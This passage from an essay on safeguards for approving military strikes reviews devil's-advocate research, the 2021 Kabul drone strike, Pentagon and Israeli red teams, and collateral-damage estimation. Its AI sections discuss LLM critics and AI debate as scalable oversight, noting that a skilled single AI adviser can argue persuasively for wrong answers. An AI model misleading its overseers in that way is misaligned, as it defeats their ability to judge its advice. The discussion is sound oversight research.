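Field evidence is less favourable to disagreement. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of disagreement within teams and found that teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. Struggling teams probably argue more, so poor performance may be causing some of the disagreement. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that every disagreement in a headquarters is a safeguard.

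The loss of satisfaction also matters less for approvers than for managers. A company needs its managers to commit to a plan because they have to carry it out, but the procedure may be meant to leave an approver with doubts. The danger is that commanders will drop a critic whom everybody finds tiresome. People also disliked the forcing steps that helped them most.

### Can someone act the part?

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

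In the first, each participant sat at a table with three others, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people would choose a low figure, and every participant did. The messages that appeared to come from the other three were scripted so that two of the three agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The last two conditions used the same arguments, word for word.

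Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. They seem to have used the role-played criticism to practise defending that position.

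The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the position she argued, and one known to agree with it. Again, the dissenter followed the same script in every condition.

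The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure. Only participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. So a dissenter lost her effect once the experimenter had asked her to play a role, even though she believed her position and everyone knew it. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with a role-player because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

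Paying less attention to an assigned critic is partly rational. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed strikes have a serious flaw. An assigned critic objects to all 100, so the approver can't learn from the objection alone whether a strike is one of the 10. Now suppose an analyst who speaks up only when she disagrees objects to 8 of the flawed strikes and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 17 strikes she opposes, 8 are flawed, so her objection raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47% before she gives any reasons. An assigned critic has to rely entirely on the quality of the reasons. But this can't explain Nemeth's whole result, because participants knew that one of the devil's advocates was sincere.

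Her experiments are also a limited guide to approvals. Neither task had a correct answer, and an approver needs to spot a flaw more than to think of many creative solutions. The critic only typed from a script and could not investigate the case or respond to participants, which is a weaker form of devil's advocacy than a subgroup that studies a plan and argues with the people who wrote it.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested the same question on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone already favoured the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. The researchers also varied whether the group used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Differences in confidence partly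 explained this, presumably because a less confident group has more reason to look for contrary evidence.

A headquarters could ask the staff privately what they think before it appoints a critic. If somebody already opposes the strike, that person should make the case in their own name. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that they could lose their influence if they were named the official devil's advocate, even if the aim was to protect them. Assigning someone to play the critic is then a fallback for meetings where everybody agrees.

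### When the missing fact is in the room

An assigned critic did better when a group could find the right answer only by combining what its members knew. In this situation, which psychologists call a hidden profile, each member has some facts that everyone knows and some that no one else has. Groups often fail because they spend their time on the facts that everyone shares.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon tested devil's advocacy on this problem in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Their groups tried to solve a murder mystery designed by Garold Stasser. In some groups, one member had the job of questioning assumptions, probing the others' reasoning and encouraging them to think differently. Roberto (2012) reports that these groups performed much better than groups without a critic.

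The result seems to contradict Nemeth, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the murder mystery, even an insincere question can prompt another member to mention the clue that settles the matter, so the critic doesn't have to persuade anyone. Nemeth's participants had no hidden facts to bring out, so a critic could influence them only by changing how they thought. Many flawed orders resemble the murder mystery because different people hold the relevant facts. For example, one analyst knows about the clinic and another knows that the photograph is three weeks old, but neither is in the room when the official signs.

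Discussing more of the facts doesn't always improve a group's decision. The groups in *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) discussed more information, both shared and unshared, when they followed a structured advocacy procedure than when they talked freely. Klocke (2007) tested two kinds of training, each of which used a group exercise to illustrate a bias in how groups handle information. Trained groups discussed more of the facts and favoured their initial preferences less, but they did not make better decisions. Differences of opinion did improve decisions, but only in untrained groups. The quality of the decision depended on how individual members weighed the information, not on how the group discussed it. An approver could likewise receive an excellent briefing and still weigh the evidence badly.

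### Machines as critics

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a language model as the devil's advocate for groups making decisions with advice from another AI. The critic challenged either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and only some versions could hold a conversation. Their evidence suggested that a critic who challenged the AI's recommendation could help groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. The critic usually added little to the workload, and people preferred the versions they could talk to. For an approver reviewing a machine's target list, the promising design is therefore a critic that challenges the list, regardless of what the officials in the room think.

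*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger effect from an online experiment in which 138 groups of three chose between job candidates. This was another hidden profile task, so each member knew things about the candidates that the others did not. In some groups a language model sent messages to everyone, in others it messaged each member privately, and the rest had no help. The model summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. It was not told which candidate was right, but its help raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

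That gain is big, but it came from the three kinds of help combined. Since the groups failed mainly when members kept facts to themselves, encouraging quiet members may have produced most of it. Even with help, more than four in ten groups did not agree on the right candidate. Groups with help also exchanged more messages signalling agreement, which is good when the choice is right but would worry an official whose group is about to approve the wrong strike.

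AI critics might also help junior staff who disagree with their superiors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the AI's objections had made the discussion less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought it would be better to save the energy if the result was the same either way. The researchers suspect that a moderate amount of machine criticism improves decisions, while too much overloads people and makes them stop using it. If they are right, an AI that raised twenty objections to every order could do more harm than good.

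*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) extends this idea with two versions of an AI system. In the first, the AI detects what the majority thinks and writes its own rebuttals. In the second, the member in the minority can also send it arguments privately, which it works into its messages without revealing their source. An analyst who knew about the clinic could use the second version to tell a general about it. Hiding the source would protect the analyst, but the general would see the message as one more objection from a machine that always objects. He or she would not learn the most useful information, which is that a person who knows the area thinks the strike is wrong.

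A machine critic may also repeat the errors of the system that proposed the strike if the two share a model or a data source. For example, it may object fluently to the wording of the recommendation but fail to notice that the system mistook a bus for an armoured carrier.

### Two AIs before a human judge

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have developed a method close to dialectical inquiry, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers and a less informed person decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this method, mainly with human debaters. Judges answered hard questions about a text they had not read, while the debaters had read it and could show them short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for one answer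 and was wrong half the time.

The single-adviser setup is closer to how approvers receive a machine's recommendation today. The researchers also found signs that greater skill made debates more reliable but single advisers less reliable, because a skilled adviser defends a wrong answer more convincingly. If that holds for AI, an official who hears from only one system could become easier to mislead as the system improves.

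Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again beat a single adviser. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where they had no such information.

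An approver usually has less information than the system, which is the situation where debate worked best. But in the reading tasks, the text contained the answer, and a quotation from it was reliable evidence. Two systems arguing about a strike might both quote the same mistaken intercept, and a judge could not discover the error from their arguments. One of the two answers in the experiments was also always right, whereas a commander might be choosing between two bad plans. The models in these debates are now old, and it is uncertain whether human judges would do as well when today's more persuasive models are debating.

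### What a useful critic needs

Four conditions for a useful critic recur in this research, although the experiments seldom varied them one at a time.

Access to the raw evidence is the best-supported condition for a useful critic. Critics helped most in hidden-profile tasks, where the missing facts were spread among the group's members, and debate helped most when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. So the critic needs the images, the intercepts and their dates, and permission to call the analyst who supplied them.

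Critics should also speak before the leader does. In a 1977 experiment by M. L. Flowers, groups whose leaders encouraged discussion and held back their own opinion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leaders announced a preference early. In the experiments on time pressure, hurried people tended to stay with whichever answer came first, which suggests a similar danger. If a general opens the meeting by saying that the strike looks fine, a critic who tests the plan must also contradict the general.

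Time to prepare probably explains some of the gap between Nemeth's scripted devil's advocates and the more successful ones. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth approves of a more demanding exercise, in which someone spends several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then defends the case under questioning. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as an organization can get without a real dissenter. There is time for it before a standing approval, such as a rule on how many civilians each strike may put at risk, but not before a strike on a car that will drive away by noon. The red team that a US Air Force review recommended after the mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021 would often have hours at most.

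The planners also need to answer the critic on the record. In ordinary devil's advocacy, they must revise or defend the plan until both sides are satisfied. Requiring the approver to type a reply is probably a weaker substitute, since it worked no better than plain warnings about a manipulative chatbot. The reply should come from whoever wrote the plan, cite evidence and reach the approver before the signature. A headquarters could then count how often objections change orders. If they change only one order in 500, either the plans are excellent or the critic is being ignored, and an exercise with deliberately flawed orders would show which.

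## What happened when armed forces and intelligence services appointed critics?

Armed forces tend to appoint critics after a disaster, and the few public cases suggest that a critic can refine a decision but often can't reverse it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, an Air Force general recommended a red team for such strikes. The Pentagon included red teams in a reform plan in 2022, then abandoned much of the work in 2025. Israel has had a permanent devil's advocate unit for about 50 years, which reportedly warned about Hamas shortly before the attack of 7 October 2023.

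### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the U.S. evacuation. Intelligence staff expected ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, to attack again before the evacuation deadline of 31 August. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that more than 60 reports of imminent threats had arrived in the 36 hours before the drone strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of the intelligence pointed to a particular compound and to a white Toyota Corolla.

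On 29 August, a strike cell in Qatar, a team that watches drone video and directs attacks, began following a white Corolla it had linked to suspicious locations. Its analysts watched the car for eight hours while also tracking other vehicles and threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organization based in California.

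During the day, Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag, which alarmed the analysts because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Ahmadi also filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the analysts mistook the containers for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that all of this was ordinary in a city with water shortages, where Corollas are common.

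Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander in Kabul, gave the final authorization, according to The Washington Times (2021). The missile killed three men, including Ahmadi, and seven children. Video from about two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound whom nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. CNN reported that the CIA warned that civilians were probably present, but only after the missile had been launched.

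Central Command first announced that the strike had eliminated an imminent threat. But according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of nine witnesses learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead. The documents come from an unfinished Central Command investigation, and The New York Times had to sue to get them, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). McKenzie called the strike a "tragic mistake" 19 days after it happened.

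Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. An analyst who suspects a bomb sees that a bomber would collect a bag, but also needs to ask how often an innocent driver would. Suppose that the bag, the containers and a stop at a suspicious address would each appear on 90% of bombers' journeys and 60% of innocent ones. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a bomb by only 1.5, and all three together by about 3.4. They would raise a 1% chance that this was the right Corolla to about 3%. The figures are invented, but they show how people can watch a car for eight hours and grow much more certain without learning much. More time probably made things worse here, because it gave the analysts more ordinary events to misread.

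### A critic for the strike cell

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike, according to his official fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). His full report is secret, so the public knows his findings mainly from that sheet and a press conference.

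Said found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the analysts had connected it to the wrong house and car. The teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add context only by typing into a secure chat, so people who might have doubted the story were not part of the conversation.

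He recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing within the strike cell and with its supporting teams, and a review of how the military assesses whether civilians are present. For the first, he proposed assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge its conclusions by pointing out that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign" (Air Force Times, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed the report, and the Pentagon passed the recommendations to Central Command and Special Operations Command (Army Times, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021).

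Said limited his recommendations to hurried, defensive strikes in cities. He thought the usual counterterrorism strike was different because staff gather intelligence for it over several days. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target is the wrong one. Staff became convinced of their theory within eight hours in the Kabul case, and a week could make them more certain, but it would also give a red team more time to test the theory.

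Besides scepticism, a critic in the Qatar strike cell would also have needed time and authority. They could have asked how many white Corollas there were in Kabul, or asked somebody to find out who used the building where Ahmadi collected the bag. But three days after losing 13 people, the commanders might not have been willing to wait for the answer. Said thought the decision "understandable" given the perceived threat, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). If the critic had spotted the child, they would have needed the authority to stop the launch within two minutes.

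Austin left discipline to the commanders responsible and in December 2021 accepted their advice to punish nobody. Ahmadi's employer, Steven Kwon, had already asked how there could be a mistake when no one had acted wrongly. One answer, based on Said's findings, is that several people each made a reasonable inference and nobody had the job of questioning the whole chain.

### What the Pentagon planned, staffed and cut

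The recommendation reappeared in broader form in August 2022, when Austin released the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. Objective 5, on misidentified targets and cognitive bias, covered the whole process of choosing and approving targets, not just emergency strikes in cities.

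The problem was wider than Kabul. CNA (2024), a research organization that works for the US military, reviewed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm over two decades and identified cognitive bias and false assumptions as one of four types of failure. The others were breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, and failure to explore ways of reducing harm.

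Under Objective 5, each combatant command, such as Central Command, had to write its own red-team procedures, train staff before deployment to recognize bias, and publish a policy on how to identify targets. The Army had to set up a school for red teams. The plan proposed defining a red team as a trained group that explores alternatives independently and can act as a "devil's advocate". But it left commanders free to adapt the procedures to their missions, and Objective 5 did not give red teams the power to halt a strike.

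The planned staffing was small. Eight commands would each get two full-time red-team posts at first and probably four later, with four more at each subordinate headquarters responsible for strikes. Filling one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. Two people could therefore help review plans and train others, but they could not sit with every strike cell that worked through the night.

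The best account of what followed is the Department of Defense Inspector General's (2026) evaluation of the plan, conducted between October 2024 and September 2025 and published on 13 May 2026. The evaluators found progress up to February 2025. The Army reopened a red-team school and held its first course from August to October 2023. Commands ran red-team training and issued some policies. The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive American raids, developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it in rehearsals and before deployment. Training was the easier part to establish, but it was the weaker remedy in the medical research on forcing functions.

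The definition of a red team also became weaker when it entered doctrine. The plan had allowed improvised teams only at lower levels and called for trained members who considered the "civilian environment" as well as the enemy. The definition that the evaluators quote from the joint intelligence manual describes an "ad hoc organizational element" that explores alternatives from the perspective of "adversaries and others". It doesn't mention training or civilians, so a commander could satisfy it by asking any available officer to raise objections.

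Another gap concerned how certain staff must be before they attack. The plan required the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, to standardize the terms for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff put common terms into its manuals, but the evaluators objected that manuals only give advice and that nobody had defined the confidence needed to identify a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required that. Without a defined threshold, a critic would find it hard to argue that the evidence falls short.

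The work then stalled. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported commands on civilian harm. The Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the policy that carried it out. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center. The Army stopped paying the red-team instructors without waiting for a decision. The center lost many of its staff, and an official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm work by March. The Joint Staff said the red-team courses closed because they had not met the required funding threshold, and that it was exploring replacement training with a center at the University at Albany.

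When the plan's schedule ended in September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives, and the evaluators rated Objective 5 "at risk". The defense secretary still had not announced a decision in April 2026. By then, US forces had attacked thousands of targets in Iran. Nobody outside the military can tell whether a red team reviewed any of them, or whether a working red-team program would have caught a mistake such as the attack on the school in Minab.

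The policy office maintained that it was complying with the law because the center still had full-time staff. It also said it would finish reviewing its civilian harm policy by the end of 2026, so the program could still recover in some form. It is not publicly known whether Central Command ever placed a permanent critic in its strike cell. The evaluators tracked policies, courses and posts, and their report does not describe any strike that a red team questioned.

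### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel's appointed critics have a longer history and are more firmly established. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, although its military intelligence service had seen their armies massing. Its leaders held to what Israelis call "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. In 1974 the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, faulted this belief and urged the government to develop independent assessments outside military intelligence.

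Military intelligence also created a small department to argue against its own analysts. Israelis know it by an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud, *ipcha mistabra*, which means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the service's research division, describes it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), a paper for the Brookings Institution. Experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking criticize the analysts' papers and write opposing ones. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody considers likely. Their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers, so a research chief who dislikes the criticism can't suppress it.

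On paper, this unit had access to the intelligence, time to prepare and a direct route to the top, which are most of what the previous section found a useful critic needs. According to Israeli press reports after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the unit's head had warned in writing in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation, contrary to the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. The military has not published those papers, and the reports do not establish whether they warned of a mass invasion or only of rising tension, so it is unclear how close the unit came to predicting the attack.

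Its warning did not change the prevailing assessment. According to findings that the Israeli military published in February 2025, officers had for years wrongly believed that Hamas wanted calm and that a large ground assault was unrealistic. The New York Times had reported in 2023 that Israel obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals-intelligence service warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Her objection was sincere and based on a specific observation, yet it also failed, which suggests that the devil's advocates' artificial role was not the main problem.

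Repetition may also weaken a permanent critic's warnings. If the unit had written 20 papers a year about unlikely disasters, it would have written 1,000 by 2023, nearly all about events that never happened. Readers would judge its next objection only on the evidence, as they would any assigned critic's, and a general who already thought Hamas was deterred would probably find that evidence weak. The unit could avoid this by labeling its routine exercises and reserving a separate kind of warning for cases where its officers actually believed the assessment was wrong.

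Commanders also had to act on the warning, for example by moving troops to the Gaza border or calling up reservists. Such measures are expensive, and a general who orders them looks foolish if the threat never materializes. A critic of a proposed strike has an easier task because delaying a strike often costs less than preparing for a war, though someone still has to order the delay.

### The red team before the bin Laden raid

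In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts thought that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had traced a courier there, but they had no photograph of bin Laden and no source who had seen him. Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, urged the White House to let a fresh team test the case. Peter Bergen tells the story in *Manhunt* (2012), drawing on interviews with Leiter and other participants. By his account, Leiter warned that if the operation went wrong, a later inquiry would ask why no one had red-teamed the intelligence. Officials did not want to repeat the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002.

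Leiter's analysts looked for other explanations of what the CIA had seen, such as a different fugitive living in the compound, and found none more convincing. But they were less confident than the people who had built the case. According to Bergen, their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 60%, while one lead CIA analyst put it at 95%. Leiter presented the results to President Obama and his advisers on 28 April, arguing that even 40% was far better than anything they had had in the previous decade. The next day Obama approved a helicopter raid, which killed bin Laden on 2 May.

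The red team probably made the decision better informed, but did not change it. Obama told his advisers that the odds were about even, and he approved the raid on that basis. The lower estimate also gave him another reason to prefer a raid to bombing the compound, because soldiers could establish who was inside, while bombs might have killed a stranger's family without revealing who lived there. The red team was only part of the reason for that choice, since planners had been preparing the raid for weeks.

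The episode also shows how an approver can struggle to use a critic's answer. Obama later complained that the competing percentages had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. In a 2015 article on the search for bin Laden, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued that the differing estimates were useful and that officials should have combined them into a single figure. A simple average of 40%, 60% and 95% would be 65%, noticeably better than a coin flip. A weighted average might be better, because the red team's estimates and the CIA's relied on the same evidence.

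The soldiers found bin Laden, so the analyst who said 95% was closer to the truth than Leiter's red team. But one outcome can't show whose estimate was sounder. If the team had reviewed ten such cases and the target had been there in five, its caution would look well judged.

### Why such cases mislead

Outsiders usually learn about critics from inquiries into failures, which makes critics look less useful than they are. Suppose a command considers 1,000 strikes, 20 of which would kill civilians by mistake, and a red team stops 12 of the 20. The public would see eight strikes that killed civilians despite the red team's review, and might reasonably conclude that red teams don't work. The families spared by the other 12 decisions would never know that anyone had proposed to bomb them. Even the Kabul strike might have remained a reported success if journalists had not traced Ahmadi's movements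 and contradicted the official account.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. The red team on bin Laden is famous because the raid succeeded and participants were glad to talk about it. If the soldiers had found a local businessman instead, Leiter's 40% estimate might be remembered as a warning that the president ignored.

These cases can't provide a success rate, but they show specific ways a critic can fail. In Kabul, people who might have corrected the strike cell could reach it only by text. In Israel, the critics could reach the most senior officers but could not make them act. Neither group had the power to hold an order until someone answered an objection, and no public case tests that power.

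A command could produce much better evidence by counting how often objections changed its orders and later checking what was in the buildings it had decided not to strike. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the effects of its civilian-harm plan, and the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. When officials cut the red-team courses a year later, they could not have known whether the graduates had prevented any mistaken strikes.

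## Do required statements of foreseeable effects make approvers understand an order?

A written forecast can help approvers understand an order if its author has to make specific claims about the particular strike and somebody later checks them. The US military already estimates civilian harm before most planned strikes. Its method covers bomb damage to nearby buildings carefully but leaves out several common causes of civilian deaths, such as people walking into the area or explosives stored inside the target. Experience with surgical checklists and environmental impact statements suggests that a compulsory form achieves little when people only have to show that they completed it.

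### What the law requires attackers to foresee

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which should include any official whose signature an order requires. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also refrain from any attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate.

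The word "expected" means the test depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on what happened. In Galić (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An approver who could have learned about a clinic by asking therefore has a poor excuse for not knowing.

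Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. So a headquarters with a drone overhead and a day to spare has to check more than a platoon under fire does. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the standard when it makes extra precautions possible.

The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it. India, Israel and Turkey never signed it, while Russia and China are parties. According to the casebook of the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, the rules on conducting hostilities also exist in customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. Lawfare reports that the US targeting manual takes its language on precautions from the protocol.

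Article 57 gives no number at which harm becomes excessive. It also does not require anyone to write down the effects they expect, so an approver could make the whole judgment privately.

### How US forces estimate civilian harm

US forces use a calculation called a collateral damage estimate to help commanders make this judgment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method in detail. A 2024 version replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same five levels of analysis.

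Before estimating anything, the analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then draws a zone around the target, within which the weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians, and looks for homes, schools and other protected places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which usually means a smaller zone and tighter restrictions on the weapon:

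1. Level 1 uses a single radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory.
2. Level 2 uses a radius for precision-guided weapons.
3. Level 3 uses a radius for the particular warhead and its fuse setting.
4. Level 4 generally assumes that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, which absorbs fragments, and considers how strongly the neighbouring buildings are built.
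5. Level 5 estimates how many civilians the attack will kill or injure.

The Level 5 formula multiplies the affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the number of people per thousand square feet and by a "casualty factor". When a buried bomb affects a neighbouring building, the factor is 0.25 if only the outer half of the radius reaches the building and 1.0 if the inner half does.

Suppose an apartment block beside the target has three floors of 50 by 40 feet, or 6,000 square feet in all. Half of that area lies within the radius, but only in its outer part, where the analyst counts a quarter of the people present as casualties. If a table gives four residents per thousand square feet at night, the estimate is 3 × 4 × 0.25, or three casualties. If it gives one by day, the result is 0.75, which the analyst rounds up to one.

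Under the 2015 method, the analyst compares these numbers with a cut-off set for the operation. With a cut-off of two, the estimate would be "low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If every estimate exceeded the cut-off, the strike would need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that authority.

An official can easily misread the word "low", because it covers both a strike in an empty desert and a strike likely to injure nine people when the cut-off is ten. The full entry gives the level and the number of casualties, so an approver has to read more than that word.

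The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski Yager, a Human Rights Watch official who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that a cut-off forced commanders to discuss how much harm they would accept. But it could also lead them to treat any number below it as acceptable, even when the target was worth little.

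### What the estimate leaves out

The 2015 method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also excludes secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off fuel or munitions at the target. Analysts must warn the commander if they have no images less than 90 days old, so they can use an 80-day-old photograph without this warning, although families may have moved in since.

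These omissions matter in practice. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. In more than half of these, one or two civilians died after entering the target area while the weapon was on its way. Khan thinks a wider camera view or another drone might have prevented many of these deaths. The records also include strikes for which observers reported "no civilian presence" while families were asleep indoors during the Ramadan fast. The 2015 instruction warned analysts to consider religious holidays, but that warning helps only if the people watching the video know that families may be indoors when a street is quiet during Ramadan.

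The worst documented failure of an estimate may be the bombing of Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2–3 June 2015. Two Dutch F-16s attacked an Islamic State car-bomb factory after the American general commanding the coalition approved the target. According to The Intercept (2022), the estimate identified a single shed as the only civilian structure at risk. The factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives, and the blast killed at least 85 civilians and reportedly damaged 6,000 homes.

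Central Command's chief of targets defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate" because the method did not cover secondary explosions. He wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking it "just to make the CDE 'executable'". This can save lives, for instance when a planner moves the aim point away from an apartment block, but at Hawija the staff were refining a number that left out the main danger. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, issued six months later, included updates drawn from the war against the Islamic State but still excluded secondary explosions on the ground that nobody could predict them consistently. It asked commanders only to "remain cognizant" of the risk.

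Yager, the former adviser, pointed out that planners may be unable to predict the effects of such an explosion but can know that explosives are present and roughly how large a blast they could cause. A statement could have given the approver a range of possible blast sizes and a warning, instead of mentioning only a shed.

Estimates for individual strikes also miss the damage that accumulates over a campaign. A strike that cuts a hospital's power line may do little harm if the hospital has a second line, but the next strike might cut that one. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) describes a RAND review of the coalition's 2017 campaign to take the Syrian city from the Islamic State. The review found that commanders paid close attention to casualties from each strike but "largely ignored" the effect on people's livelihoods. The campaign left about 60–80% of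 the city uninhabitable. CNA's *From Aspiration to Action* (2024) reports similar long-term damage in Mosul, including to essential services and medical care.

### How predictions compare with actual harm

The favourable evidence comes from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who reports in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the estimation process caused collateral damage. The claim depends on how much of the damage the military detected. Even if the figure is right, his breakdown of the causes suggests that better estimates would prevent few deaths. Misidentified targets caused 70% of the cases of harm, and weapons malfunctions caused 22%. Only 8% came from a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm, which is the decision the estimate supports.

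An estimate of the number of neighbours at risk can be precise but useless if planners have misidentified the target, as they did in the Kabul strike. A statement of effects therefore has to cover the chance of misidentification.

Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* maintains that the military had never calibrated its estimates against real outcomes. It cites an American strike in Mosul in March 2017 that killed 105 civilians whose presence the military had not known about. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon responds that its method is rigorous and routinely updated with weapons and strike analysis. Both may be true, since weapons tests can measure how far a fragment flies but not how often people are inside a building thought to be empty.

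### What a useful statement contains

A single expected number of casualties hides too much. A strike with a 5% chance of killing 100 people and a strike certain to kill five have the same average, but an approver might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. A useful statement should therefore describe the range of outcomes and what they depend on. For the invented order with which this subject began, an autonomous attack on "class 7" targets, it might read:

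- Intended effect: destroy up to four mobile air-defence radars tonight, so that transport aircraft can cross the area before dawn.
- Worst plausible effect: the weapon mistakes a generator truck beside the clinic for a radar, kills 30 patients and staff, and closes the only clinic within 40 kilometres.
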